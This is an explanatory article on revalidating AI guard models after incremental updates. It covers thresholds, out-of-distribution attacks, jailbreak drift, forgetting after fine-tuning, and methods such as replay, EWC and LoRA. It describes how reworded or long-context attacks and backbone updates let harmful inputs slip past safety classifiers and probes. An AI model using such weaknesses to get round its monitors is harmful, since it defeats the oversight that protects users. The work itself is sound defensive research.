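# Regression testing and revalidation of guard models after incremental updates

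## What is a guard model, and why does each update put its test results in doubt?

A guard model is a classifier that screens the inputs or outputs of an AI system and labels them harmful or harmless. The model it screens is called the protected model and is usually a chat assistant built on a large language model. Well-known guard models include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. All three are language models that their developers trained further to classify content instead of holding conversations, and they are usually much smaller than the models they protect.

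Companies keep the classifier separate from the assistant partly so that they can change it independently. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a guard model for Russian-language traffic, notes that the operator can alter moderation behaviour without retraining the assistant. Guard models therefore change often, and test results for one version may not hold for the next.

### From input to verdict

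A guard model can check the user's prompt before the protected model answers, or the draft answer before the user sees it. If it labels the text harmful, the surrounding software blocks or rewrites the text, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe in *AdaptiveGuard*. Because some answers look harmless until one knows the question, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, switched to a classifier that reads the prompt and answer together. They also use a probe, a very small classifier whose input is not text but the protected model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes while processing text. The probe therefore needs almost no extra computation. Many guard models also take in a written policy that lists the kinds of harm to look for, and some return a harm category and a short reason along with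 the label.

The label usually comes from a score, such as the probability that the guard model assigns to the verdict "unsafe". The guard model flags an input when its score passes a threshold. To set the threshold, developers score a set of harmless inputs and pick the value that only a chosen share of them exceeds. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) defines the threshold as the (1 − α) quantile of the harmless inputs' scores, where α is the chosen share, or false-alarm budget. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a budget of 1%, ten prompts score above the threshold.

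The usual measures all come from four counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a guard model screens 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the guard model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 80 of 179, or 45%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 80 / (2 × 80 + 99 + 20), or 0.57. F1 depends heavily on the mix of harmful and harmless inputs. With 100 of each, the same recall and false positive rate would give an F1 of 0.88.

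Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, and at high volume even a small error in the expected false positive rate can mean many more false alarms. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email classifier that sends 500 legitimate messages a day to human analysts at a false positive rate of 1%, and 750 at 1.5%. Larger errors are common when the harmless inputs used to set the threshold differ from real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold of one attack detector for 5% false positives on a curated set of instructions, then ran it on prompts from real users. The actual rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across four protected models.

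Researchers often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks at its chosen threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.942 on one family of attacks but caught only 11.4% of them after they reset its threshold on real user traffic. Nearly all the missed attacks scored just below the threshold, and lowering it enough to raise the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% would have caught them. Thresholds can also be hard to tune for guard models that reason in writing before they answer. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of one such model's scores were at zero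 or one, which leaves almost no room for adjustment.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An input is in-distribution for a guard model if the model's training data included inputs of its kind, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if its form, topic, language or attack type was absent from that data. The same input can therefore be in-distribution for one guard model and OOD for another. Outsiders can often only guess which it is, because developers seldom publish all their training data.

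First, an attack can take a new form, in which a familiar harmful request has unfamiliar wording or packaging. Yang and colleagues tested the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard on 100 plainly worded harmful prompts from a public dataset, and it flagged 72%. They then rewrote each prompt in three forms that they believed were absent from its training, keeping the harmful intent unchanged. Llama Guard flagged 50% of the prompts in the first form, 20% in the second and 12% in the third. With 100 prompts per form, each figure is uncertain by up to about ten points either way, which is far too little to explain the 60-point fall from 72% to 12%.

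A wider comparison points the same way, though its evidence is thinner. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B did best on the public prompts, with 91.0% correct, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 dropped by only 6.5 points, but it had scored just 56.2% on the public prompts. The gap is partly due to Young having written the new prompts to get past guard models. It may also be partly due to public test prompts having leaked into training data, which Young could not rule out.

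A new harm category, by contrast, involves new content in an ordinary form. *SafeVision* (2025), which introduces an image guard model, tested several models on eight categories missing from its own training set, including gambling, bullying and cults. Each model received a written policy and four worked examples. The older specialised guard models still did clearly worse than general-purpose vision models with no guard training. Specialisation had apparently reduced their ability to follow a policy they had not seen before.

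Guard models' performance also varies by language. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test set built around African languages, found that every family of guard models scored highest in English, where the best had an F1 score above 97 out of 100. The models did not score as well in languages with little training data.

A change in conversation format is easier to overlook, because the topic and wording can stay the same. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measured recall on harmful text as the surrounding text grew from about 250 words to about 32,000. Recall fell by an average of 50 points across 15 guard model configurations. Llama Guard 4 fell from 55.5% to 7.3%, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard lost only 15 points. The share of harmless text correctly passed hardly changed on average, so an operator who watched only for false alarms would have noticed little. Spreading a conversation over several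 turns can have a similar effect. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), a small version of Llama Guard 3 reached an AUROC of only 0.695 on conversations written by people, while Qwen3Guard reached 0.997.

### Why guard models need frequent updates

Attackers change what they send, so inputs that were rare or unknown when a guard model was deployed become common later. The best measurement of this drift is in *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), which uses 3,900 attacks and 19,650 harmless prompts, all dated between February and December 2023. Most of the attacks came from archived copies of a website where users voted for the ones that worked, and the researchers used the votes to estimate how common each attack was on a given day. The harmless prompts came from logs of real chatbot use.

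When a detector trained on the first month of data was left unchanged for the next nine, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. At a threshold that allowed 0.1% false positives, the unchanged detector caught 95.8% of attacks over the whole period, while a detector retrained every week caught 99.7%. The weekly retraining did not need new human labels, because the detector's own verdicts on the past week's traffic worked as well.

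However, when Piet and colleagues tested the weekly-retrained detector on two types of machine-generated attack absent from their data, it caught only 10% of one and 14% of the other, counting only the attempts that drew a harmful answer. Routine retraining keeps pace with gradual change but does little against a new kind of attack until someone discovers it and adds it to the training data. The dataset also leaves out attackers who study the detector and work around it, so drift in service is probably faster than these figures suggest.

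*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security company Sangfor dealt with 15 new threat scenarios in two months of 2026, although its manual process could handle only three or four a month.

### Kinds of update

An incremental update is any change to a deployed guard model short of building a new one. Full retraining and replacing the base model are borderline cases, since they keep little of the old version. A change to the protected model also counts, although it leaves the guard model's own files unchanged.

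| Kind of update | What changes |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The cut-off; the scores stay as they were |
| Policy text | The written rules that the guard model reads with each input |
| Added rule | A hand-written pattern or blocklist beside the classifier |
| Small fine-tune | Some or all of the weights, through brief training on new examples |
| New harm category | The set of labels, and usually training data and weights too |
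| Full retraining | All the weights, trained again on a revised dataset |
| New base model | The language model from which developers train the guard model |
| Compression | The numerical precision of the weights, to make the model cheaper to run |
| Serving software | The code, settings and prompt template around the guard model |
| Protected model | The text or activations that reach the guard model |

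A policy edit can change a guard model's verdict on any input, even though it changes no weights and may look too minor to need testing. Some guard models are built to take such edits. *SingGuard* (2026) lets the operator narrow, widen or replace the policy at the moment of use, and *Persona Guardrail* (2026) is updated mainly by revising a readable list of permitted and forbidden intents. Tests run under the old wording may not cover the new one. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that Meta trained and tested Llama Guard within one fixed list of harms at a time.

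The prompt template, the fixed text that the serving software wraps around each input, can matter as much. Young ran five guard models with seven templates each, without changing the weights. Accuracy varied by 1 point for Qwen3Guard-8B and by almost 21 points for the smaller ShieldGemma. Compression carries a similar risk, at least in chat assistants. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) reviews earlier studies which found that a compressed model can keep its general usefulness while its safety behaviour gets worse.

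An updated model can also perform badly if it keeps the old model's threshold. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six candidate models for deciding when an assistant should offer help, a different task from guarding that uses a threshold in the same way. The threshold that gave 2% false alarms differed more than threefold among the six. In the worst case, a model lost 28 points of F1 when run at another model's threshold.

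Changes to the protected model affect probes most, because a probe depends on one model's internal activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, left probes unchanged while updating the models beneath them. Compressing the protected model lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases, and fine-tuning it did so in 43% to 54%. The false positive rate can also rise when AUROC stays steady. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept both the probe and a threshold set for 1% false positives. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of their 18 main comparisons, and in the worst it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, though AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

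Guard models that read text are easier to reuse with a different protected model, as Duan notes, but changes in the surrounding system can still affect them. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that when an operator connects an assistant to a document library, and the guard model reads the retrieved documents along with the prompt, harmless documents can push the guard model's verdict towards "safe".

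### Why testing falls behind

A test result describes one version of a guard model, defined by its weights, threshold, policy text and the setup of the surrounding software. Validation is the tests and reasoning that support a claim about how that version performs. After an update, the claim needs revalidation, which means either running new tests or arguing that the old ones still apply.

New tests for in-distribution inputs are easy to make. The developer holds back labelled examples from the training data, runs each new version on them and compares the counts. Tests for OOD inputs take more work because the developer does not already have the inputs. Somebody has to write them, translate them or find them by attacking the guard model. This last method, called red-teaming, takes the most effort. Cunningham and colleagues red-teamed four successive systems. Testing the last one took an estimated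 1,736 hours of human effort and about 198,000 attempts, and found one serious vulnerability. Replaying recorded attempts against a new version takes far less effort, but people devised those attempts to defeat the old version, and the new one may have different weaknesses.

Updates are too frequent for developers to repeat such an effort each time. Repeating 1,736 hours of red-teaming for each weekly retraining would occupy more than forty people full time. A developer who updates weekly will therefore have current results mainly for familiar inputs, and will rely on tests of a version that has since been replaced for unfamiliar ones.

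## How does an update damage what a guard model could already do?

A guard model stores everything it has learned in one set of weights. Each weight affects verdicts on many kinds of input, so a change that improves verdicts on one kind can worsen them on another. Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when developers train a model further on new data.

### How new examples move old verdicts

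Fine-tuning changes a guard model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the training program runs the model on a small batch of examples, compares its verdicts with the correct labels and computes a gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to reduce the error. The program then moves each weight slightly in its direction. If the batches contain only new examples, the calculation doesn't measure how the step affects the model's verdicts on old ones.

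A toy guard model with invented numbers shows the effect. It adds up points for three features of a request and flags the request if the total is above 2.5. The point values are 2 for a dangerous topic, 1 for asking for instructions, and −2 for a fictional setting, because most fiction in the original training data was harmless. The model therefore misses harmful requests framed as fiction. Its developer trains it only on examples of those requests. Every new example has all three features, so each training step raises all three point values equally. The table shows the totals after each value has risen by 0.6.

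| Request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions, plainly worded | 3.0, flagged | 4.2, flagged |
| Harmful instructions, posing as fiction | 1.0, let through | 2.8, flagged |
| Harmless news question on a dangerous topic | 2.0, let through | 2.6, flagged |
| Harmless request for instructions | 1.0, let through | 1.6, let through |

The patch works, but it has also moved the boundary between harmful and harmless, so the model now classifies the news question as harmful even though it has nothing to do with fiction. The news question is a negative flip, an input that the old version classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. If the batches had included similar news questions labelled harmless, training would have kept the value for dangerous topics lower and put more of the correction on the fictional setting.

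In a real guard model the features are not fixed. The earlier layers compute them, and training changes those layers too. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked out what happens to an old input's internal state in a simplified two-layer network:

change in h_old ∝ −(1/n) Σ (k_new · k_old) δ_new

Here h_old is the internal state for an old input, n is the number of new examples, and k_new and k_old are the vectors that represent a new and an old input. Their product is large when the two inputs are similar. The last term, δ_new, is the gradient of the error on the new example. The internal state for an old input therefore changes most when the input resembles the new examples and the gradients for those examples point the same way, because gradients that point in different directions largely cancel out.

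Palit and colleagues tested this on a small language model that had memorised facts about invented people. They fine-tuned it on facts about new people, with answers drawn from only one half of the possible answers. Accuracy on old facts with answers in the other half collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. When they subtracted the shift common to all the old facts, only the slow decline remained.

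The experiments tested factual memory, not guard models, but many guard models have only two possible answers, and a patch made up of missed attacks contains only the answer "unsafe". If the mechanism carries over, such a patch will push most scores towards "unsafe" together. Resetting the threshold could largely correct a shift that all inputs share, because the shift leaves their order unchanged, but it could not correct drift that differs from one input to the next.

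A model can keep an ability even when its test scores collapse after training. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on ten examples written to make it obey every instruction. Its safety score, the share of harmful requests that it did not answer harmfully, fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten examples of refusals then restored the score to about 99%, though ten examples are far too few to teach safety from scratch. In a controlled experiment with invented biographies, accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. After brief retraining on half of the old task's data, the model scored 96% or more on the other half.

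An update can hide a guard model's ability or erase it. Users lose the ability either way, but a developer can restore a hidden one with a few old examples.

### Why scores on familiar inputs can rise while others fall

The toy example involved one test input and one patch. Research on image classification gave a more general account of why models do worse on unfamiliar inputs after an update. In the early 2020s, researchers usually adapted a pretrained model by fine-tuning all its weights, even when they cared about out-of-distribution inputs. The alternative, linear probing, takes less compute because it leaves the pretrained layers unchanged and trains only a new final layer. Fine-tuning was known to do better on in-distribution inputs.

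Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared fine-tuning with linear probing on ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image sets. In one pair, the models trained on satellite images of North America and were then tested on images of Africa and Europe. Across all ten pairs, fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on familiar images, compared with 83% for linear probing, but 59% on unfamiliar images, compared with 66% for linear probing.

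Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like the training data but barely changes those of other inputs, although both pass through the same final layer. In a simplified case, a model must output the sum of two quantities, a and b. Pretraining has given it the right feature, a + b, and the final layer multiplies this feature by a number that starts at zero. In every fine-tuning example, b is zero.

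With linear probing, the final number rises to 1 and the model is right everywhere. With full fine-tuning, the final number and the weight on a rise together until their product is 1, at about 0.79 and 1.27 respectively. The weight on b stays at 1 because b never appears in the training data. The model is still exactly right on inputs like the training data, but it multiplies b by 0.79 and so underestimates it by about a fifth. In a guard model, b could stand for a language or conversation format missing from the patch.

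Kumar and colleagues proved a version of this for simple linear networks and observed the predicted distortion in real networks. The effect depends on good pretrained features and a large difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. On the two image sets that closely resembled the training data, fine-tuning did better than linear probing.

The result does not transfer directly to guard model updates, because it compares two ways of adapting a model, not one model before and after a patch. The theory also predicts more damage when the final layer starts out badly wrong, as a new, randomly initialized one does. Training the final layer first and then fine-tuning the whole model gave an average out-of-distribution accuracy of 69%, higher than either method alone. A working guard model already has a trained final layer, so a small patch should distort its features less than the original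 fine-tuning did. Adding a harm category that needs a new output is closer to the case that Kumar and colleagues studied.

Later work tracked out-of-distribution (OOD) performance during a single training run. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained language models on an arithmetic card game in which the jack, queen and king each counted as 10, and tested them with the values 11, 12 and 13. Accuracy under the unfamiliar rule peaked early and then fell, while accuracy under the familiar rule kept rising. The error on held-out familiar examples also kept falling, so the usual check for overfitting would have missed the drop in OOD accuracy.

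The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematical reasoning. Between the checkpoint with the best out-of-distribution (OOD) score and the end of training, the model's in-distribution average rose from 59.7 to 62.5, while its OOD average fell from 55.3 to 51.1. Its score on one of the OOD tests, which measured safety, fell from 74.5 to 70.1. Choosing the earlier checkpoint for its high OOD score exaggerates the fall somewhat, and these were reasoning models, not guard models. Still, a developer who picks the checkpoint with the best in-distribution score could easily pick one from after the OOD score peaked.

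Choosing a guard model by its score on public prompts can be misleading. In Young's tests, Nvidia's Nemotron guard model got 64.8% of public prompts right, beating Granite Guardian 3.2, but only 24.1% of newly written prompts, about half of Granite Guardian's score. These tests compared different products, not successive versions of one model.

### When harmless training data broke a guard model

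The most dramatic report of forgetting in guard models is *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), by Hossain, Puppala and colleagues. They studied what happens when a company adapts a guard model to its own field using only harmless data. They fine-tuned Granite Guardian 3.0 (two billion parameters), Llama Guard 3 (eight billion) and WildGuard (seven billion), each on 2,000 random examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers. Training made three passes over the data and used LoRA, a method that needs little compute because it changes only small add-on matrices.

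The researchers tested behaviour by giving each model 20 harmful prompts and searching its output for words of refusal. After fine-tuning, Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0%, and all 20 of its outputs were ambiguous, meaning that they neither refused nor gave harmful help. Ambiguous outputs can be dangerous in deployment because software that blocks only on a clear "unsafe" verdict would let the prompt through.

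The researchers also measured how the models represented 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts internally. Two of their measures matter most:

- **Fisher score:** the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activations, divided by the spread within the two groups. A higher score means that the groups are easier to tell apart.
- **CKA (centred kernel alignment):** how far the prompts keep the same pattern of similarities to each other after training. A value of 1 means an unchanged pattern and 0 means that nothing of it remains.

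The last refusal column below gives the results with FW-SSR, the researchers' proposed remedy.

| Guard model | Refusals, original | Refusals, fine-tuned | Refusals, with FW-SSR | Fisher score, original to fine-tuned | CKA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% | 0% | 75% | 0.68 to 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% | 0.97 to 1.01 | 0.83 |
| Llama Guard | 5% | 15% | 25% | 0.62 to 0.47 | 0.83 |

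Hossain and colleagues explain the collapse with the specialisation hypothesis. They argue that a guard model represents the difference between harmful and harmless in a few internal directions, which makes it efficient but fragile. As evidence, they cite that 77% of the change in Granite Guardian's activations occurred within a "safety subspace" of 32 directions. However, most of those directions capture variation of any kind among the test prompts. Only one, the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, is specific to harm. Much of any large change would therefore fall inside the subspace, whether or not it was related to safety.

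They also conclude that CKA and the Fisher score predict safety behaviour better than how far activations move. Granite Guardian fits this well, but WildGuard and Llama Guard do not. Both had a CKA of 0.83, yet WildGuard's refusals fell while its Fisher score rose slightly, and Llama Guard's refusals rose while its Fisher score fell. Three models are also too few to establish which measures predict safety behaviour.

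### How far to trust the collapse

The refusal test suits chat assistants better than guard models, which normally output labels and have no reason to apologise or decline. The unmodified Llama Guard "refused" only one of 20 prompts, and 90% of its outputs counted as ambiguous. Yet the Llama Guard model that Yang and colleagues tested flagged most plainly worded harmful prompts. The keyword search evidently did not measure Llama Guard's ability to classify, so the model's apparent improvement from 5% to 15%, a change of only two answers, means little. Granite Guardian's fall from 17 refusals to none is far too large to be chance, but it is also a measure of refusals rather than correct labels.

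Another problem is that Alpaca teaches a model to answer questions, whereas a normal guard patch consists of inputs with harm labels. Part of the damage may therefore be that the models started answering prompts instead of giving verdicts, while still being able to tell harmful from harmless. This cannot fully explain the damage to Granite Guardian, because the two groups of prompts also became indistinguishable inside the model. But a complete loss of internal structure could also come from a technical failure in one training run, and the results don't show how much repeated runs vary.

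A separate test of WildGuard gives more consistent evidence of a substantial loss, though one far short of a collapse. Using prompts from four public collections and Llama Guard as the judge, Hossain and colleagues found that the attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning. It rose on all four collections, and from 10% to 40% for malware and hacking.

The study shows that a short run of harmless but unsuitable training can seriously damage a guard model. It does not show how much a model forgets after a routine patch of labelled examples. Piet and colleagues tested weekly retraining, which is much closer to routine practice, and found that it improved detection over nine months. A company that fine-tunes a guard model on its own documents or chat logs, without harm labels, has more reason to worry about damage.

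### The proposed penalty

FW-SSR, short for Fisher-Weighted Safety Subspace Regularization, adds a term to the training error that grows when the model's internal response to a fixed set of reference prompts changes:

total error = task error + λ × Σ ‖F ⊙ Uᵀ(h_new − h_old)‖²

The term h_new − h_old is the change in a reference prompt's activations since the start of training. Multiplying by Uᵀ keeps only the part inside the safety subspace, and F gives more weight to directions in which the activations are large. The penalty sums the result over several layers and averages it over the reference prompts. The factor λ sets the penalty's strength. It rises when the task and penalty gradients point in opposite directions, and falls when they point in similar directions.

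With FW-SSR, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the test prompts after the same fine-tuning, and its CKA was 0.98. WildGuard's attack success rate dropped to 3.6%, below the original 9.2%. The penalty protected some categories less than others. For physical harm, WildGuard's attack success rate was 0% both before and after ordinary fine-tuning but 10% with FW-SSR. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to the reference set, which had only 38 different harmful prompts and covered physical harm poorly.

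The paper's figures for Granite Guardian's recovery are also inconsistent. In the main results, the distance between the harmful and harmless groups is 12.19 in the original model and 11.36 with FW-SSR, a recovery of 93%. The discussion of a plot of the same model gives distances of 20.39 and 2.80, a recovery of only 14%. The refusal rate suggests that the penalty did help, but it is unclear how much of the internal structure it preserved.

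### How much the training settings matter

Some of the loss attributed to fine-tuning may come from poorly chosen training settings. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on Dolly, another collection of harmless instructions. With ordinary settings, the model gave harmful answers to 16.0% of harmful prompts. Changing the learning rate (the size of each training step), the batch size and the length of training cut this to 4.6%, and the model scored slightly better on a test of general usefulness.

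Averaging the weights during training worked even better. After each step, the researchers blended the current weights into a running average that began with the original model, which kept the weights from moving suddenly away from the original. Harmful answers fell to 2.7%, with usefulness close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. The choice of data also mattered, since fine-tuning on a third instruction collection, ORCA, produced almost no harmful answers even without these precautions.

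A formula in Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, helps explain why the settings have such an effect. If the old training ended near a minimum of its error, the increase in that error after new training is at most about

½ × ρ × ‖Δθ‖²

where ‖Δθ‖ is the distance that the weights have moved and ρ measures how sharply the old error curves upwards around the minimum. Moving the weights half as far cuts this limit to a quarter. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that models whose weights had moved further gave more harmful answers. When they added random noise to the weights, safety disappeared before general usefulness did.

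Tuned settings and weight averaging helped much less on a harder set of disguised harmful prompts, which are closer to the out-of-distribution inputs that concern guard model developers. The Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 58% of these prompts after ordinary fine-tuning, 49% with tuned settings and 37% with weight averaging. The tuned model also answered fewer harmless prompts, 75% instead of 80%.

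Poor training settings do not obviously explain Granite Guardian's collapse either. Hossain and colleagues used a moderate learning rate and LoRA, which cut harmful answers from 16.0% to 3.7% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The two studies are hard to compare, however, because Kim and colleagues tested only chat models. Training on instructions and answers changes a guard model's task but not a chat model's.

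### Who bears the loss

An average can also hide which inputs a model has forgotten. Ung and colleagues trained a Llama 2 base model to label statements about 13 social groups as toxic or not toxic, a task similar to a guard model's. They then trained it further on one of three sets of general-knowledge or science questions and tested the labelling again. Accuracy started at about 91% and fell by 4 percentage points after one set, 7 after another and 38 after the third, which left it near chance.

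The third set consisted of yes-or-no questions, so its answers were binary, like the toxicity labels. This similarity may have made the interference worse, but three sets are too few to separate its effect from the effects of other differences between the sets.

Accuracy fell most on statements about Muslims in all three cases. After the science questions, it fell by 14.3 points on these statements, compared with 6.9 points on average. After the yes-or-no questions, accuracy for the worst-affected group fell about 10 points more than the average. Statements about Jewish and Native American people were also repeatedly among the worst affected. Ung and colleagues define "biased forgetting" as a group's loss in accuracy minus the overall loss.

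The cause of the difference between groups is unknown. The researchers found that models forgot more on tasks with sharper curvature (ρ in the formula above), and that toxicity labelling had a sharper minimum than any of the question sets, but they did not measure curvature for each group. As in the Granite Guardian experiment, the second round of training was unrelated to labelling harm, so a normal guard patch may do less damage. But a developer who checks only average accuracy after a patch could approve a version that has become much worse at recognising abuse of one group.

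## How can a guard model be updated so that it forgets less?

Developers can limit forgetting in two broad ways. They can keep training the existing weights but limit how much the weights change, for example by mixing in old examples, penalising large changes or averaging the new weights with the old ones. This makes forgetting less likely but cannot rule it out for any input, because the shared weights still change. Developers can instead leave the existing weights alone and add a separate component, such as a new classifier or a stored rule. The old verdict on an input then stays the same as long as the new component does not act on that input.

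### Replay

Replay mixes old training examples into the new training data, most simply by putting a few in every batch. Each update is then based on errors on both old and new examples, which limits changes that would make the model's verdicts on old examples worse.

Dark Experience Replay (DER) also stores the scores that the old model gave to each kept example, and penalises the new model for departing from them:

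total error = error on new examples + λ × average of ‖f(x) − z‖²

Here x is a stored example, z is the old model's scores for it, f(x) is the updated model's scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike a label, which gives only the right answer, a score also shows how close the decision was. Keeping a guard model's scores stable should also help an existing threshold stay valid.

A-GEM (Average Gradient Episodic Memory) uses the old examples as a check instead of training on them directly. At each step the program computes one gradient, g, on the new examples and another, g_old, on the stored ones. If g · g_old is negative, the step would increase the error on old examples, so the program removes the conflicting part:

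corrected g = g − (g · g_old / ‖g_old‖²) × g_old

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared these and four other methods on chat models, not guard models. They first taught a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to refuse harmful requests, using 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on school maths problems, film reviews or programming tasks. The table shows how often it gave harmful answers to harmful prompts afterwards, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

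| Method | How it limits forgetting | After maths | After film reviews | After programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Not at all | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| DER | Replay with old scores | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Refresh Learning | Replay with a short unlearning step before each training step | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| A-GEM | Old examples correct conflicting steps | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
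| Learning without Forgetting (LwF) | Penalty on changes in the model's internal states | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| MagMax | Merging of weights after training | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | Penalty on changes to important weights | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |

The three methods that stored old examples preserved safety best. Alssum and colleagues prefer DER overall, because Refresh Learning lost eight points of accuracy on the film reviews. DER also did better than LwF on two other chat models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B.

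DER needed few old examples. For the maths task, the researchers stored 250, equal to 5% of the new data. In a harder test, one in ten new examples paired a harmful request with a harmful answer. DER then gave harmful answers to 2.3% of prompts with 250 stored examples and 3.5% with only 50. When the share of harmful examples doubled to one in five, DER's rate was still only 3.5%, but LwF's rose sharply to 55.6%. The nearest equivalent for a guard model is a patch with many wrong labels, such as attacks marked harmless.

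In the test with one harmful example in ten, replay also led to more false refusals: the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with 3.0% for LwF. DER's stored examples were harmful prompts paired with refusals. A guard model developer who replays only old attacks could raise the false positive rate in the same way, so the store should also contain harmless inputs that resemble attacks.

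Replay protects only the kinds of input in the store, so the developer still has to retest the rest. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are a particular problem because the model trains on any OOD test inputs the developer adds to the store, and those inputs can no longer test how it handles unfamiliar material.

### Adding new input formats

The best evidence from an actual guard model comes from an update that added new formats while keeping some old ones in training. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) started with the smallest Qwen3Guard, a 0.6-billion-parameter model that classifies prompts and answers. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite each one as a longer conversation, a log of an AI agent using tools, and a log of several agents working together. They kept the original prompts and answers in the training set.

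Pham and colleagues trained the model to classify each version of a case correctly, represent versions of the same case similarly, and avoid high confidence in a verdict when it did poorly on other versions of the case. They then tested it on agent logs in an unfamiliar layout and on two sets of inputs that came with their own written policies. F1 rose by 56.6 points on the agent logs and by 60.5 and 18.3 points on the policy tests. On standard tests of prompts and answers, F1 fell by only 0.35 points on average, and no test changed by more than about one point.

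Much of this retention may be due to replay. Some of the tests of old abilities came from the same four public datasets as the training cases, so they measured performance on familiar inputs. F1 can also stay almost unchanged when many individual verdicts change, if about as many improve as get worse. The result is still encouraging, because a very small guard model learned new formats without an obvious loss on its original task.

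### Penalties on important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which dates from 2017, needs no old examples during the new training. It ties each weight to its old value, and the tie is stronger for weights that matter more to the old task:

total error = error on new examples + Σᵢ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

- θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ,old is its value before the update.
- Fᵢ is the weight's importance, called its Fisher information. Developers estimate it before the update by taking the gradient of the log-probability of the correct answer on each old example, squaring it and averaging over the examples.
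- λ sets how strongly the penalty counts against the new task.
- Σᵢ adds up the penalty over all the weights.

Moving a weight with an importance of 4 by 0.1 adds the same penalty as moving a weight with an importance of 0.04 by 1. The penalty resembles the limit ½ × ρ × ‖Δθ‖² in Ung and colleagues' account of forgetting, but it uses a separate curvature for each weight instead of a single ρ.

EWC gave mixed results in Alssum and colleagues' experiments. It worked well after training on the film reviews but left the harmful-answer rate at 44.8% after training on maths. After training on the programming data, the model solved only 8.5% of test problems, compared with 20.7% after plain fine-tuning, so the penalty also hindered learning. One weakness is that the formula treats each weight separately, although weights act together.

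For OOD inputs, a bigger weakness is that the importance values come from old examples. A weight that matters only for a language missing from those examples gets a low value, so the update can change it freely. Penalties on internal states similarly give direct protection only to behaviour that their examples bring out. LwF compares the old and new models' states on the new examples, and FW-SSR, the penalty that Hossain and colleagues tried on Granite Guardian, uses a fixed set of reference prompts.

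### Low-rank adapters

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. A layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W now computes

Wx + BAx

where A and B are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, A and B together hold about 65,500, or 0.4% as many. Removing the addition restores the old model exactly, which makes it easy to undo a bad update.

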